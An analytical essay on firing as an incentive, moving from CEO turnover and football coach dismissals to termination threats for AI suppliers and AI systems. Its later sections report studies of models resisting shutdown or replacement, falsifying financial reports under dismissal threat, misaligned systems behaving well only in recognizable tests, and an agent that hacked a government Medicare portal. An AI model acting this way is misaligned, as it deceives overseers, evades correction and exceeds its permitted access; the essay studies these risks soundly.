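Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, tested whether boards separate bad luck from bad conduct when they dismiss chief executives. They collected 3,365 changes of chief executive at 3,042 firms between 1993 and 2009, and classed 875 of them as forced. They split each firm's stock return into the part predicted by its industry's return and the remainder, which they treated as the firm's own, and then estimated how each part affects the rate of dismissal.

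Boards only partly filter out industry luck when they decide whether to dismiss an executive. A fall in the industry component of a firm's stock return from its 90th to its 10th percentile doubles the probability of a forced departure, whereas complete filtering would leave that probability unchanged. In one set of estimates in Jenter and Kanaan's *Internet Appendix* (2014), a return 20 percentage points lower raises the dismissal rate by about 68 percent if the shortfall is the firm's own and by about 33 percent if it comes from the industry. When performance is measured by operating profit instead of stock returns, boards seem to do hardly any filtering, though the estimate for the industry component is less precise.

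In *Robust Models of CEO Turnover*, Fee, Hadlock and colleagues (2015) reach the opposite conclusion, using a sample of 60,816 firm-years from 1991 to 2007. Much of their criticism concerns how researchers decide which departures were "forced". Firms rarely admit to firing a chief executive, so researchers usually rely on press reports and, where the press gave no reason for the departure, on whether the executive was under 60. Journalists may be quicker to call a departure a firing when the firm has done badly, which would make performance look more important than it is.

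The estimated share of chief executives who are fired depends heavily on how firing is defined. Press reports describe only about 1 percent of chief executives a year as forced out, while about 11 percent leave in total, excluding those who die, fall ill, leave in a takeover or move straight to another executive job. In the larger firms, nearly 5 percent a year leave with a severance payment. Only about 5 percent of all departing chief executives under 60 take a top job at another listed firm, so it is hard to believe that most of them wanted to go.

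Whichever definition Fee and colleagues use, turnover is much higher at firms that do badly compared with their industry, but about the same in the best- and worst-performing industries. They find an industry effect only when they make particular modeling choices, such as using a measure of returns that gives extreme years a lot of weight. They conclude that boards generally judge executives against their industry, as the theory recommends.

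I don't think biased press reports can explain the whole disagreement.

If journalists merely relabeled ordinary retirements as firings during downturns, departures labeled voluntary would become rarer in those years, but they don't in Jenter and Kanaan's data. The two studies also cover different firms and measure returns differently. It is still unclear how much boards blame executives for downturns, or whether most boards do so at all.

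### How many departures performance explains

Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, ask how many departures would not have happened if the firm had done well, which avoids having to decide who was fired. Their sample has 2,727 changes of chief executive in 23,399 years of service between 1993 and 2011.

In the best-performing tenth of firms, about 8 percent of chief executives leave each year. Jenter and Lewellen treat this as the rate at which executives leave for reasons unrelated to performance, such as age. The rate in the worst-performing tenth is about 18 percent, and they attribute the difference to poor performance. By this method, performance accounts for 38 percent of all departures. A second method, which allows for some performance-related departures even among the best firms, gives 55 percent. Earlier studies typically classed 13 to 21 percent of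 departures as forced.

Under the new measure, the rate of performance-induced departures falls only from 7.0 percent in an executive's second year to 5.3 percent after seventeen years or more. The rate of departures classed as forced falls from 4.6 to 1.0 percent over the same span, which looks like growing leniency. But most long-serving executives are over 60, and the usual method counts nearly all departures at that age as retirements. Jenter and Lewellen find that these recorded retirements are more common when the firm is doing badly.

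The measure includes executives who chose to leave after performing poorly, so it does not show how often boards fire them. It also can't show whether the poor performance came from bad luck, low ability or lack of effort.

Jenter and Lewellen also find evidence against the theory that boards gradually learn an executive's fixed ability. Under that theory, old results should count as much as new ones, and each new result should matter less as the record grows. Instead, boards respond to the last three or four years and ignore earlier ones, and for at least the first ten years of an executive's tenure they remain about as sensitive to new results as at the start.

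Jenter and Lewellen suggest that an executive's ability or fit with the firm may change often. A contract designed to motivate could also make boards appear to have short memories, because a late failure lowers the agent's promised value by as much as an early one, and his earlier record no longer matters once he reaches the level at which pay begins. Evidence that boards have short memories therefore doesn't show whether they fire executives to select for ability or to motivate them.

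### Why boards fire so few executives

Chief executives are rarely fired openly. Luke Taylor, a finance professor at Wharton, said in The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011) that 2 percent of Fortune 500 chief executives were openly fired each year, and that nobody had a benchmark for judging whether that was too few.

Taylor (2010), in *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, built a model in which boards learn about an executive's ability and pay a cost to replace him. Taylor calculated how large that cost must be for the model to match the actual rate of forced departures, and found that the average board behaves as if replacing the chief executive would cost shareholders at least $200 million.

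Only a small part of boards' reluctance to fire chief executives reflects a real cost to shareholders, such as severance pay. Taylor attributes most of it to entrenchment, where boards avoid firing executives for reasons that don't benefit shareholders. For example, a director may be friends with the chief executive or may not want to admit hiring the wrong person. Taylor estimates that shareholder value would rise by 3 percent if this reluctance disappeared.

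Taylor infers the $200 million figure from the low rate of forced departures, so it depends on counting them correctly. If many departures recorded as voluntary were dismissals, as both Fee and colleagues and Jenter and Lewellen suggest, boards are less reluctant to fire than the figure implies. Meng's post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog also quotes a finding of Taylor's that boards of large firms fire more executives than is best for shareholders after the fact, though the result was not statistically significant. Boards would do this if they carried out threats of dismissal in order to motivate executives.

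A board that finds it hard to fire people has to motivate them in other ways. In the running example, the principal had to raise the bonus from 1.68 to 2.71 when she forgave nine in ten bad results. Lyman estimates the size of this effect for chief executives by combining a learning model like Taylor's with a contract that motivates through both pay and the threat of dismissal. The data cover 42,513 firm-years between 1994 and 2019, during which firms fired about 3 percent of executives each year.

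Lyman finds that average executive pay would fall by 9.1 percent without entrenchment. Entrenchment adds about $907,000 a year to the pay of executives in the top fifth for ability, but only about $45,000 to the pay of those in the bottom fifth. More independent boards make little difference, since the estimated cost of replacing an executive is only about 15 percent higher where boards are less independent.

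If the model is right, these figures measure how strongly pay replaces the threat of dismissal. They do not test whether pay replaces that threat, because the model assumes that boards combine the two optimally. Luck also matters a great deal in Lyman's estimates, where about one in four executives at the 90th percentile of pay is less able than the average replacement.

### Coaches who lost and coaches who played badly

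Football provides a better way to separate luck from performance. A match has few goals, and a shot that hits the post may bounce in or out. Analysts therefore calculate expected goals, the number of goals an average team would have scored from the same chances. They use data on thousands of earlier shots to estimate the probability that each shot goes in, given factors such as its distance and angle to the goal.

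Flepp and Franck (2021), in *The Performance Effects of Wise and Unwise Managerial Dismissals*, used expected goals to classify dismissals in European football as wise if the team had played badly and unwise if it had played reasonably well but had bad luck. They then compared each group with teams that had a similar spell but kept their coach.

Teams did better after a wise dismissal than similar teams that kept their coach, but after an unwise one they did no better than equally unlucky teams that made no change. The comparison group is essential because bad luck tends to end by itself. A team that fires an unlucky coach will therefore usually improve, and the club may wrongly credit his successor.

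Van Ours (2026), in *Dust in the Wind*, studied seven seasons of the top Dutch league, in which clubs replaced 31 of 126 coaches before the season ended. Bookmakers' odds measure how many points each team should have won given its opponents. A coach can disappoint by winning fewer points than expected, or by having his team create too few chances and allow too many.

Over the whole season, both kinds of disappointment make dismissal more likely by similar amounts, so Dutch clubs do use the better evidence. But they also react to the last three results. Each extra point from those matches lowers the rate of dismissal by about a third, while the quality of play in them has no detectable effect. Those three results don't help predict the next one once the odds are known, so clubs seem to be giving weight to something close to noise.

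Results improved after a change of coach. To test whether the change was responsible, van Ours compared these seasons with others in which the same club had been equally disappointing but kept its coach, and found that results improved by a similar amount. Unlike Flepp and Franck, van Ours does not separate the effects of wise and unwise dismissals, and 31 replacements are too few to rule out a benefit in some cases. Van Ours also cites a 2013 review of 91 studies of dismissed top executives, which found no statistically significant overall effect on performance.

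### When punishing bad luck makes sense

A board that fires more executives in downturns isn't necessarily making a mistake. Jenter and Kanaan consider several defenses and test some of them.

A large firm's conduct may affect its whole industry's performance, which would make the firm's executive partly responsible for that performance. But the industry effect is also strong in firms that make up less than 1 percent of their industry, which are too small to influence it much.

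Downturns may also reveal more about an executive, because a recession tests skills that the board could not observe in a boom. If so, the effect should be larger for new executives, about whom the board has most to learn, but it isn't. *CEO Turnovers Due to Poor Industry Performances* describes a related theory by Eisfeldt and Kuhnen (2013) that this evidence doesn't rule out. In that theory, industry conditions change which skills a firm needs, so an executive who suited the firm in a boom may no longer suit it in a recession, however long he has served.

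A different defense comes from the theory of incentives. In *Dynamic Agency and the q Theory of Investment*, DeMarzo, Fishman and colleagues (2011) extend the model of the firm with a credit line to include lasting changes in profitability that everyone can see and the agent can't influence. They find that the best contract raises the agent's promised value when profitability improves and lowers it when profitability declines. Hoffmann and Pfeil (2010) made a similar case for rewarding luck.

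The running example shows why. Suppose bad results have left the agent with a promised value of 1.75, half the 3.5 he needs in order to work. The principal would normally draw lots, with an even chance of keeping him. But news is about to reveal whether the industry faces a long boom or a long slump, which are equally likely. Keeping him would be worth 60 to her in a boom and 20 in a slump.

| What she does | Chance of keeping him in a boom | Chance of keeping him in a slump | Her average profit |
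|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the news | 50% | 50% | 20 |
| Lets the news decide | 100% | 0 | 30 |

The agent has an even chance of keeping his job whether the news or a lottery decides, so his promised value and his earlier incentive to work are the same. The principal gains from using the news because she avoids firing him when he is most valuable to her.

Responding to news about luck is consistent with the informativeness principle, even though it looks like a violation. The principle concerns evidence about effort, and this news contains none. The principal uses the news because it changes the value of the relationship. The argument therefore applies only to luck that lasts. If a slump is over by the time she decides, it gives her no reason to treat the agent differently.

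### What the evidence can't separate

Jenter and Kanaan find that industry performance has a large effect on the dismissal of executives who are doing worse than their peers and little effect on the dismissal of those who are doing better. The contract in the example would produce this pattern, since the news matters most for an agent close to the firing threshold. A board would also produce it if it learned more from poor performance in a downturn, or if it wrongly blamed executives who already look weak.

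It is hard to tell from share prices whether dismissals in industry downturns are mistakes. Prices fell by roughly 2 percent around announcements of forced departures, and by about the same amount whether the industry was doing well or badly. If investors thought dismissals in downturns were mistakes, one might expect a larger fall then. But a dismissal can also reveal that the firm is in worse shape than investors knew, and the price change combines both effects.

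Even the football results can be interpreted in more than one way. Flepp and Franck found no improvement after clubs fired unlucky coaches, but a club that fires a coach only to carry out a threat isn't trying to find someone better.

That defense is weaker for coaches than for executives, because coaches have less to lose. Van Ours notes that a fired coach is often paid until his contract ends, sometimes finds another club in the same league that season, and rarely suffers in the long run. Clubs would also motivate coaches better by punishing bad play rather than bad luck, since they can see the difference.

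Van Ours offers another explanation, that a desperate club may fire its coach as a gamble. Suppose coaches' ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a club needs at least 0.6 to avoid relegation. A coach with an ability of 0.55 is certain to take the club down, while a newcomer has a 40 percent chance of saving it. The club is right to fire him, even though his replacement will be worse on average.

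## Whether the threat of termination can motivate an AI supplier or an AI system

A customer who buys AI services can threaten to leave after poor results, and a developer can threaten to shut down or replace an AI system that performs badly. The theory applies directly to the customer's supplier, because the supplier is a company that wants money and knows what it stands to lose. Whether the theory also applies to the AI system depends on questions that employers don't have to ask about workers, such as whether the agent that did the work will still exist a week later.

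### A supplier with a cheaper model

A company that sells access to an AI model decides which model answers each request. The customer sees only the answers, and even a good model gives some bad ones, so the company can switch to a cheaper model without the customer knowing. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, treat this as moral hazard, where using the cheaper model is shirking. In the paper, customers can also leave at any time, and the supplier doesn't know what will make them leave.

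Suppose, as in the running example, that the promised model succeeds at 90 percent of tasks and costs the supplier 1 per task, while a cheap model succeeds at 70 percent and costs nothing. For a single task, a bonus of 5 for success is then just enough to make the supplier use the promised model.

Some customers need only one success, such as a proof of a theorem, and leave once they have it. The supplier then collects exactly one bonus whichever model it uses. The promised model takes 1.11 tasks on average and costs 1.11, while the cheap model takes 1.43 tasks and costs nothing. A larger bonus doesn't help, because the supplier would collect it either way. Pay per success fails with these customers whenever

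success rate of promised model ÷ success rate of cheap model < cost of promised model ÷ cost of cheap model.

The condition is easy to meet. On a set of coding tasks that Velasevic and colleagues use, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 1.22 times as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and cost 3.36 times as much.

Paying only for unbroken success also fails if the customer leaves at the first failure, because the record then always includes a failure and the supplier is never paid. The supplier would lose 10 on average by using the promised model and nothing by using the cheap one. When the number of tasks is fixed in advance, however, this contract gets the promised model for the lowest average payment.

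### A payment that works whenever the customer leaves

Velasevic and colleagues derive a contract that uses the same running likelihood ratio as Wald's test. The ratio starts at 1 and is multiplied by 3 after each failure and by 0.78 after each success. The customer can stop whenever she likes, rather than at limits set in advance as in Wald's test. When she stops, she pays a fixed sum if the ratio is 1 or less, and nothing otherwise.

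A record with a ratio above 1 is more likely to come from the cheap model, so paying for it would reward the wrong choice. Paying for a record with a ratio below 1 rewards the right one, so the customer should pay the full sum for all of those. That sum has to be large enough for every way in which she might decide to leave. For each, it must be at least the extra cost of the promised model divided by the amount by which that model raises the chance of payment. If she stays for at most two tasks, there are four possibilities:

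| When the customer leaves | Extra cost of the promised model | Increase in the chance of payment | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one task | 1 | 0.20 | 5.00 |
| After one task if it succeeds, otherwise after two | 1.1 | 0.20 | 5.50 |
| After one task if it fails, otherwise after two | 1.9 | 0.32 | 5.94 |
| After two tasks | 2 | 0.32 | 6.25 |

A payment of 6.25 is therefore enough whatever she does. This contract makes the largest possible payment as small as it can be. The contract with the lowest average payment instead pays different sums for different records.

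If the customer stays for two tasks, an honest supplier still has a 19 percent chance of going unpaid through bad luck. The customer can reduce this risk by raising the cutoff, the highest ratio at which she pays. When the supplier uses the promised model, the ratio averages 1 whatever rule the customer uses for leaving, so it exceeds 20 at most 5 percent of the time. But a higher cutoff also means that more suppliers using a cheaper model get paid, so the payment has to rise to keep suppliers honest. Over two tasks the ratio can't exceed 9, so a customer with a cutoff of 20 would pay every supplier and deter none of them from using a cheaper model.

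The customer may not know how often each model succeeds. Velasevic and colleagues offer a substitute that needs only the promised level of quality. The score again starts at 1, and after each task the customer multiplies it by

1 + stake × (promised quality − actual quality),

where she picks the stake before seeing the result. With a stake of 2.22, the example's score changes by exactly the same factors of 3 and 0.78. She still needs to know about both models to work out how much to pay.

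They calculated how these contracts would perform using published success rates and costs from a leaderboard of 50 coding tasks, but did not audit a live service. Contracts using the substitute score cost little more than those using the full likelihood ratio, as long as the stake was roughly right. A contract designed to make a supplier prefer Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet also deterred it from using any other Claude model on the leaderboard. This isn't guaranteed in general. In an invented example, a contract failed to deter the supplier from using some models that were both worse and more expensive.

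In these contracts, the supplier is motivated by the bill the customer settles when she leaves, not by her departure as a punishment. The threat of leaving can motivate the supplier only if good results make the customer more likely to stay. A customer who stays until the first failure can use the earlier contract with no last period, in which a bonus of 1.675 is enough because the supplier wants to keep her business. The threat can't motivate the supplier if she leaves after one success, because there is then no future business to lose.

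The larger practical obstacle is probably the customer's lack of bargaining power. Velasevic and colleagues assume that the customer can set the terms, alone or with others, but most subscribers accept the supplier's price list.

### What the threat needs from an AI system

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that economists' principal-agent models fit AI systems that hand tasks to one another, because each system has information that its supervisor lacks and may have its own goals. They admit it isn't clear what a contract with such a system would be, and suggest that deployment is the nearest equivalent.

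Hidden information and conflicting goals make delegation difficult, but they aren't enough to make dismissal a useful threat. That takes four further conditions:

1. The system's choices depend on what will happen to it later.
2. Termination costs it something it values.
3. It knows the rule and expects the principal to follow it.
4. The agent that suffers the consequence is the same agent that made the choice.

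Reacting to threatening words is not enough to meet the first condition, because a system may do so without weighing what would follow. In preliminary experiments for *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. A firing threshold works through small changes in the probability of dismissal, and a system that treats all threats alike won't respond to those changes.

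If an AI system does better after its developer retrains it following bad results, it is also hard to tell whether a threat motivated it, because the training may have changed its behavior directly. Training can do this even if the system never looks ahead, whereas the threat of dismissal affects an employee only if he does.

The second condition depends partly on the developer. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers used further training to make models argue against their own replacement, on the grounds that it would waste accumulated context and unfinished work. *Existential Indifference* (2026) instead proposes training systems to have no preference for their own continuation. The proposal is untested, but if it worked, the threat of termination would not motivate those systems.

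An AI system that cares about the future may still care more about its goals than about its own operation. It then loses little if it is replaced by a copy or by a successor with similar goals. If continuing is worth 9.5 to it in today's terms, and a successor would achieve 80 percent of that on its behalf, it loses only 1.9 from termination. Shirking raises the chance of a bad result by 20 percentage points, so even if the principal terminates after every bad result, the system's expected loss from shirking is only 0.38, which is less than the 1 it gains.

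Resets don't necessarily prevent an AI system from meeting the third condition. A system with no memory of its record can still respond to a rule if the principal tells it where it stands, and under the theory it needs only one number, its promised value. It also has to believe what the principal tells it, and a system that often meets invented scenarios in testing has some reason to doubt it.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Many copies of a model may work at once, each on a single task, and each stops when its task ends. Shutting down a copy that failed therefore takes away nothing it would otherwise have had. The developer could judge the copies together and withdraw the whole model, but then one copy's lapse would hardly affect the decision, unless the copies reason alike and treat their choices as linked.

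Retraining can also turn the agent into a different one before the consequences arrive. Under the running example's rule of firing at the first bad result, the principal must also pay a bonus of 1.675 for a good result if the agent is sure to remain the same until the next period. If retraining has an even chance of making it a different agent, the bonus rises to 3.34. If retraining always does so, the bonus is 5, the same as with no threat of firing.

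### Building an agent that lasts

Some developers are building personal assistants that keep a mailbox, an account and a long memory. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proposes managing them much as firms manage staff. An assistant would earn computing power and wider permissions through checked results and lose them through failures. Before each task, it would see a short record of its length of service, budget, permissions and next review.

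In Su's persistence theorem, the discount factor *δ* measures how much of the agent's future depends on its staying the same agent. Good memory and a continuous account raise it, and a full reset brings it to zero. If the agent gains *u*<sub>work</sub> per period by working and *u*<sub>shirk</sub> by shirking, and shirking pays more in the short run, it works when

*δ* ≥ (*u*<sub>shirk</sub> − *u*<sub>work</sub>)/*u*<sub>shirk</sub>.

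The formula comes from comparing two plans. An agent that always works gets *u*<sub>work</sub>/(1 − *δ*) in total, and one that shirks gets *u*<sub>shirk</sub> once and nothing afterward.

This comparison leaves out luck, because it assumes that a shirker always loses the job and a worker never does. With a bonus of 1.675 in the running example, the agent gains 0.51 per period by working and 1.17 by shirking, so the formula gives a persistence threshold of about 0.57. But in that example a shirker keeps the job seven times in ten and a worker loses it one time in ten, so the agent is only just willing to work at a persistence of 0.95. Persistence does help, as the theorem states, but when results are noisy an agent needs much more of it than the formula suggests.

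Su also simulated the whole scheme. Removing the benefits of long service changed almost nothing, which Su attributes to bonuses that were already large enough to make the simulated agent work. The simulation therefore doesn't test whether those benefits matter when bonuses alone are too small to motivate the agent.

An experiment with real models tested the wording of incentives. It ran 60 tasks, such as finding a free slot across several calendars, under four conditions each, for 240 runs in all. In half the runs, the prompt said that the model's bonus and continued employment depended on success. Separately, half the runs used a more generous setup, with a stronger model for the more valuable tasks, more room to think, and a second attempt after a failure.

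The incentive wording had no detectable effect. In the basic setup, the success rate was 90 percent without it and 87 percent with it (*p* = 0.62). The generous setup raised the success rate to 100 percent, at 4.8 times the overall cost. On the calendar tasks with neutral wording, the rate rose from 60 to 100 percent.

These results are limited evidence about incentives. Models solved every task in the other three families under all four conditions, so only the 15 calendar tasks could have shown any effect of wording. The experiment also tested only wording, since no model received a bonus or lost a job. Replacing a model with a stronger one is closer to hiring someone better, and it doesn't motivate the first model.

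Other studies of prompt wording are inconclusive. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), prompts about money or punishment slightly lowered the performance of one small model. *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports improvements under threat, but notes that they may come from something else about the prompts, such as their complexity. These results suggest that developers can't get the effect of a termination rule just by writing a threat into the prompt, but they aren't evidence that a real and credible rule would fail.

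### How models behave when they face replacement

Su warns that anything that makes continued operation valuable to a system also gives the system a reason to protect it. In the running example, the agent must stand to lose 5 from a bad result before it will work, so it would hide a bad result if it could do so for less than 5. Noisier results require a larger penalty, which gives the agent more reason to hide bad ones.

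Human employees face the same temptation, and accounting fraud is one result. In the closest test with AI models, *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) asked four models to prepare a company's annual reports and told them that repeated losses would mean dismissal. All four reported accurately in profitable years but sometimes reported false profits in loss-making ones. The models couldn't affect the company's profits, so the experiment tested their honesty and not their effort. It was also small, with five runs per model, and comparing profitable years with loss-making ones can't separate a response to the threat from a general willingness to tell a board what it wants to hear.

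Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, had models judge whether a slightly better system should replace an existing one. Each model judged the same case twice, once as the existing system and once as the newcomer. Many often favored whichever system they were playing, though some almost never did. The bias was weaker when the researchers presented the newcomer as a continuation of the existing system, as one would expect if the threat of replacement depends on who the successor is. But a model that argues for itself in both roles may only be playing the part it was given, which wouldn't show that it has something to lose.

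*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that in earlier tests that looked at shutdown directly, the research group Palisade found that models resisted more when told they would never run again. That fits the second condition, since a permanent shutdown takes away more than a temporary one. Migliarini and colleagues mention that such findings could instead be explained by models having conflicting instructions and trying to finish the task.

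The newest test gives some support to that explanation. In *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues inserted shutdown requests into recordings of models' work and gave seven models a way to check that each request was genuine. The models complied in the great majority of cases, but none did so in every setting. When they carried on, they often cited unfinished work or doubts about the request, and some carried on even after confirming that it was genuine. Most models refused more often when the researchers removed the check.

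The reasons a model states may not be the actual causes of its behavior. If unfinished work really is the main cause, though, these models act to finish the current task rather than to be kept on for later ones. The threat of termination after a poor result would then not motivate effort, because the task is over by the time the principal has judged the result. A system may still be slow to stop when told to, so developers could face some of the resistance that Su warns about even though the threat doesn't improve the work.

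### Withholding deployment

Copies and resets weaken the threat of firing, but they also let a principal test the same agent many times without its remembering any of the tests, which no employer can do with a human worker. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) model this in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. In their model, the principal can only test the system and then decide whether to deploy it. She can't punish it or restrict what it does.

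The system may share her aims or be misaligned and prefer an action that harms her. If a misaligned system can tell tests from real work, it behaves well in every test and badly once deployed, so the tests can't distinguish it from an aligned one. If all the occasions look the same to it and it remembers none of them, it has to choose a single probability of behaving well, *p*, for both tests and real work.

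Say a misaligned system gains *R* if it misbehaves in deployment, loses 1 if it behaves well there, and gets 0 if the principal never deploys it. If she deploys only after *N* good tests out of *N*, its expected payoff is

*p*<sup>*N*</sup> × (*R*(1 − *p*) − *p*),

which is highest when *p* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1). With *R* = 4, this gives:

| Number of tests | Chance of behaving well each time | Chance of passing every test |
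|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 73% | 4% |
| 20 | 76% | 0.4% |

The system behaves well more often as the number of tests grows, because any one occasion is more likely to be a test. But it never behaves well more than 80 percent of the time, since deployment would then not be worth having. With enough tests, it is almost certain to misbehave in at least one of them. Chen and colleagues call this the screening effect, which is the selection motive applied before hiring instead of after.

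Testing can also discipline a misaligned system. If the principal values good behavior enough, she can promise to deploy any system that behaves well in, say, 79 percent of a very large number of tests. A misaligned system will then behave well slightly more often than that, so it will be deployed almost every time, and it will continue to behave well at about the same rate in real work. If it would rather behave well than not be deployed at all, she can get it to behave well every time. This is the ordinary case in the theory of firing, where the agent values the job more than shirking.

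The threat of termination disciplines an AI system, like a human agent, only if the principal can commit to carrying it out. Otherwise she would deploy any system worth deploying, and a misaligned system would behave only well enough to be barely worth deploying. Screening works without commitment if the system doesn't remember its tests. If it does remember them, the principal can keep it uncertain whether it is still being tested by varying the number of tests at random, but testing gains her nothing unless she can commit to that plan.

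The main weakness is the assumption that tests and real work look alike. Screening can still work if some clues help the system tell them apart, as long as no clue appears only in real work. Tests can be made realistic to some extent. External judges found it much harder to recognize the tests that Biyani and colleagues built from real developers' conversations than those built from standard benchmarks. The principal must also be able to tell good behavior from bad in each test, which is difficult for long or complicated tasks. Chen and colleagues note that the threat of termination may motivate a system less if it expects the principal to replace it with a successor that has similar preferences, as a developer would naturally do.

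### Whether to rely on the threat

The best argument for using such incentives is that some systems may develop a goal of continuing to operate, even if no one intends it. A developer who can't inspect a system's goals would then do better with a clear termination rule than with an unpredictable one. Replacing an AI system can also be cheap, which makes the threat more credible than a threat to fire a chief executive. Su's idea of earned permissions also limits the damage that a system with few proven results can do, even if the system doesn't respond to incentives.

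Nobody has yet shown that a real termination rule makes an AI system try harder, and copies, resets and retraining each remove a condition that such a rule needs. A developer could restore those conditions by building a system that lasts, remembers and values its own future, but that system would have more reason to hide its failures and resist being shut down. Su suggests several protections, including random checks, limited early permissions and resets that the principal can carry out without the agent's consent, but acknowledges that they don't correct a system whose goals are wrong. Every model in the theory also assumes that the principal can end the relationship, and the threat would be empty against a system capable enough to prevent that.

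A developer also needs the threat less than an employer does. She can retrain the system, restrict what it can do, or replace it because its record suggests that it will do badly again. None of these requires the system to care what happens to it. A supplier, by contrast, is a company that wants to stay in business, so a customer who ties payment or renewal to results relies on a motive the supplier already has.

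## How much an outcome record reveals about an AI system

A developer who restricts, retrains or withdraws an AI system after bad results is predicting that it would otherwise keep doing badly. She can make that prediction whether or not the system cares what happens to it. Like an employer who fires to remove less able workers, she has noisy evidence and may act against a good system or leave a bad one in place. But the failures she worries about are usually much rarer than the one bad result in ten of the running example, so she needs a great many tasks to measure how often they happen.

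### Thousands of clean tasks

Suppose the developer wants to be 95 percent confident that a system fails on fewer than 1 task in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of *n* clean tasks in a row would be 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. She needs that chance to be no more than 5 percent, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000.

By the statistical rule of three, a system that completes *n* tasks without a failure has a failure rate below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. If the system fails along the way, it takes a longer record to establish the same limit with the same confidence.

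| Failures so far | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

A good system can easily fail to meet the first row's requirement of 3,000 tasks without a failure. A system that fails on 1 task in 2,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22 percent chance of meeting it.

It takes longer still to tell two low rates apart. Say the developer would keep a system that fails on 1 task in 1,000 and withdraw one that fails on 2, and accepts a 5 percent chance of each error. In Wald's test, a failure now adds 0.69 to the score (the logarithm of 2) and a clean task subtracts 0.001. If the worse rate is the true one, the score rises by about 0.00039 per task on average, so the test takes

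2.65/0.00039, or roughly 6,900 tasks.

If the better rate is true, it takes about 8,600 tasks. A fixed-length test would need about 15,700, and the system would be withdrawn if it failed 23 or more.

With bad results at 10 and 30 percent, the same test took about 17 periods to detect a poor agent. It takes 400 times as long here because nearly every task goes well under either rate, so a success is almost no evidence of which rate is the true one. The worse system has failed about 14 times by the time the test detects it. A developer can accept that many failures if they are badly formatted spreadsheets, but probably not if they are deleted databases.

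These figures also assume that every failure shows up, that one task's result doesn't affect another's, and that the system and its work stay the same. Each of these assumptions is sometimes false for AI systems.

### Failures that never reach the record

Suppose only some failures ever come to light. The number of clean tasks needed is then about 3 divided by the product of the failure rate and the share of failures that show up. For a limit of 1 in 1,000:

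| Share of failures that show up | Clean tasks needed |
|---|---|
| All | 3,000 |
| Half | 6,000 |
| 10% | 30,000 |
| 1% | 300,000 |
| None | No number is enough |

The last row covers misconduct that leaves the outcome unchanged. Every result then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a million clean tasks leave the developer exactly where she started. (The earlier formula for the cost of false dismissal, *c*/(*L* − 1), becomes infinite at the same point.)

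A breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 came close to this. OpenAI had assigned an agent to research medical spending and was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what happened next from documents tabled in parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI later told the agency in charge that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records.

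Someone who judged the agent only by its answer about medical spending might have been satisfied, since extra data could have made the answer better. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing what the agents had done in "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The ability to store runs and search them later is an advantage of AI systems, since no employer could reread everything a worker did last year. But a search on that scale also produces false alarms, because a filter that wrongly flags one run in a million will wrongly flag a thousand in every billion.

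The review was also slow. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, and emailed the agency on 10 September. Agency staff noticed the email the next day. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported the government's public announcement on 24 September.

When failures are discovered late, recent work looks more reliable than it is. If harm takes 84 days to reach the people it affects, as it did here, a system doing 1,000 tasks a day completes 84,000 in that time. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, about 84 of those will have gone wrong without anyone outside knowing. The developer shouldn't count a task toward her 3,000 until enough time has passed for a failure to surface.

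Diligent overseers can also hide a system's failures by correcting them, which *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calls masking. In one worked example, 67 percent of a system's raw output is correct and a reviewer catches 70 percent of the errors, so 90 percent of the delivered work is correct. Anyone who looks only at the delivered work sees a failure rate of 10 percent, when the system's own rate is 33 percent. If they then remove the reviewer, failures will more than triple. Azevedo's remedy is to keep separate records of the work before and after correction, and to use the first to decide how much freedom the system gets. The example is theoretical, but the remedy takes little extra work wherever a developer already logs what the reviewer changed.

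Tests raise a similar problem if a system can recognize them. Chen and colleagues' misaligned system passes every test it can tell apart from real work, so those passes belong in the bottom row of the table. If it recognizes nine tests in ten, 3,000 clean tests provide only about as much evidence as 300 that it can't recognize. More realistic tests, like those of Biyani and colleagues, should lose less of their value this way.

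### One record for many copies

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this calculation for driverless cars in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, starting from a US rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they were no more deadly than human-driven ones. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

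Fleets have since grown much larger, which shortens the time needed. In June 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's taxi company, had 3,871 driverless cars that could use freeways. At Kalra and Paddock's pace, they would cover 275 million miles in about four months. Because the cars run the same software, each one's results are evidence about all the others, whereas one human taxi driver's record is much weaker evidence about another's.

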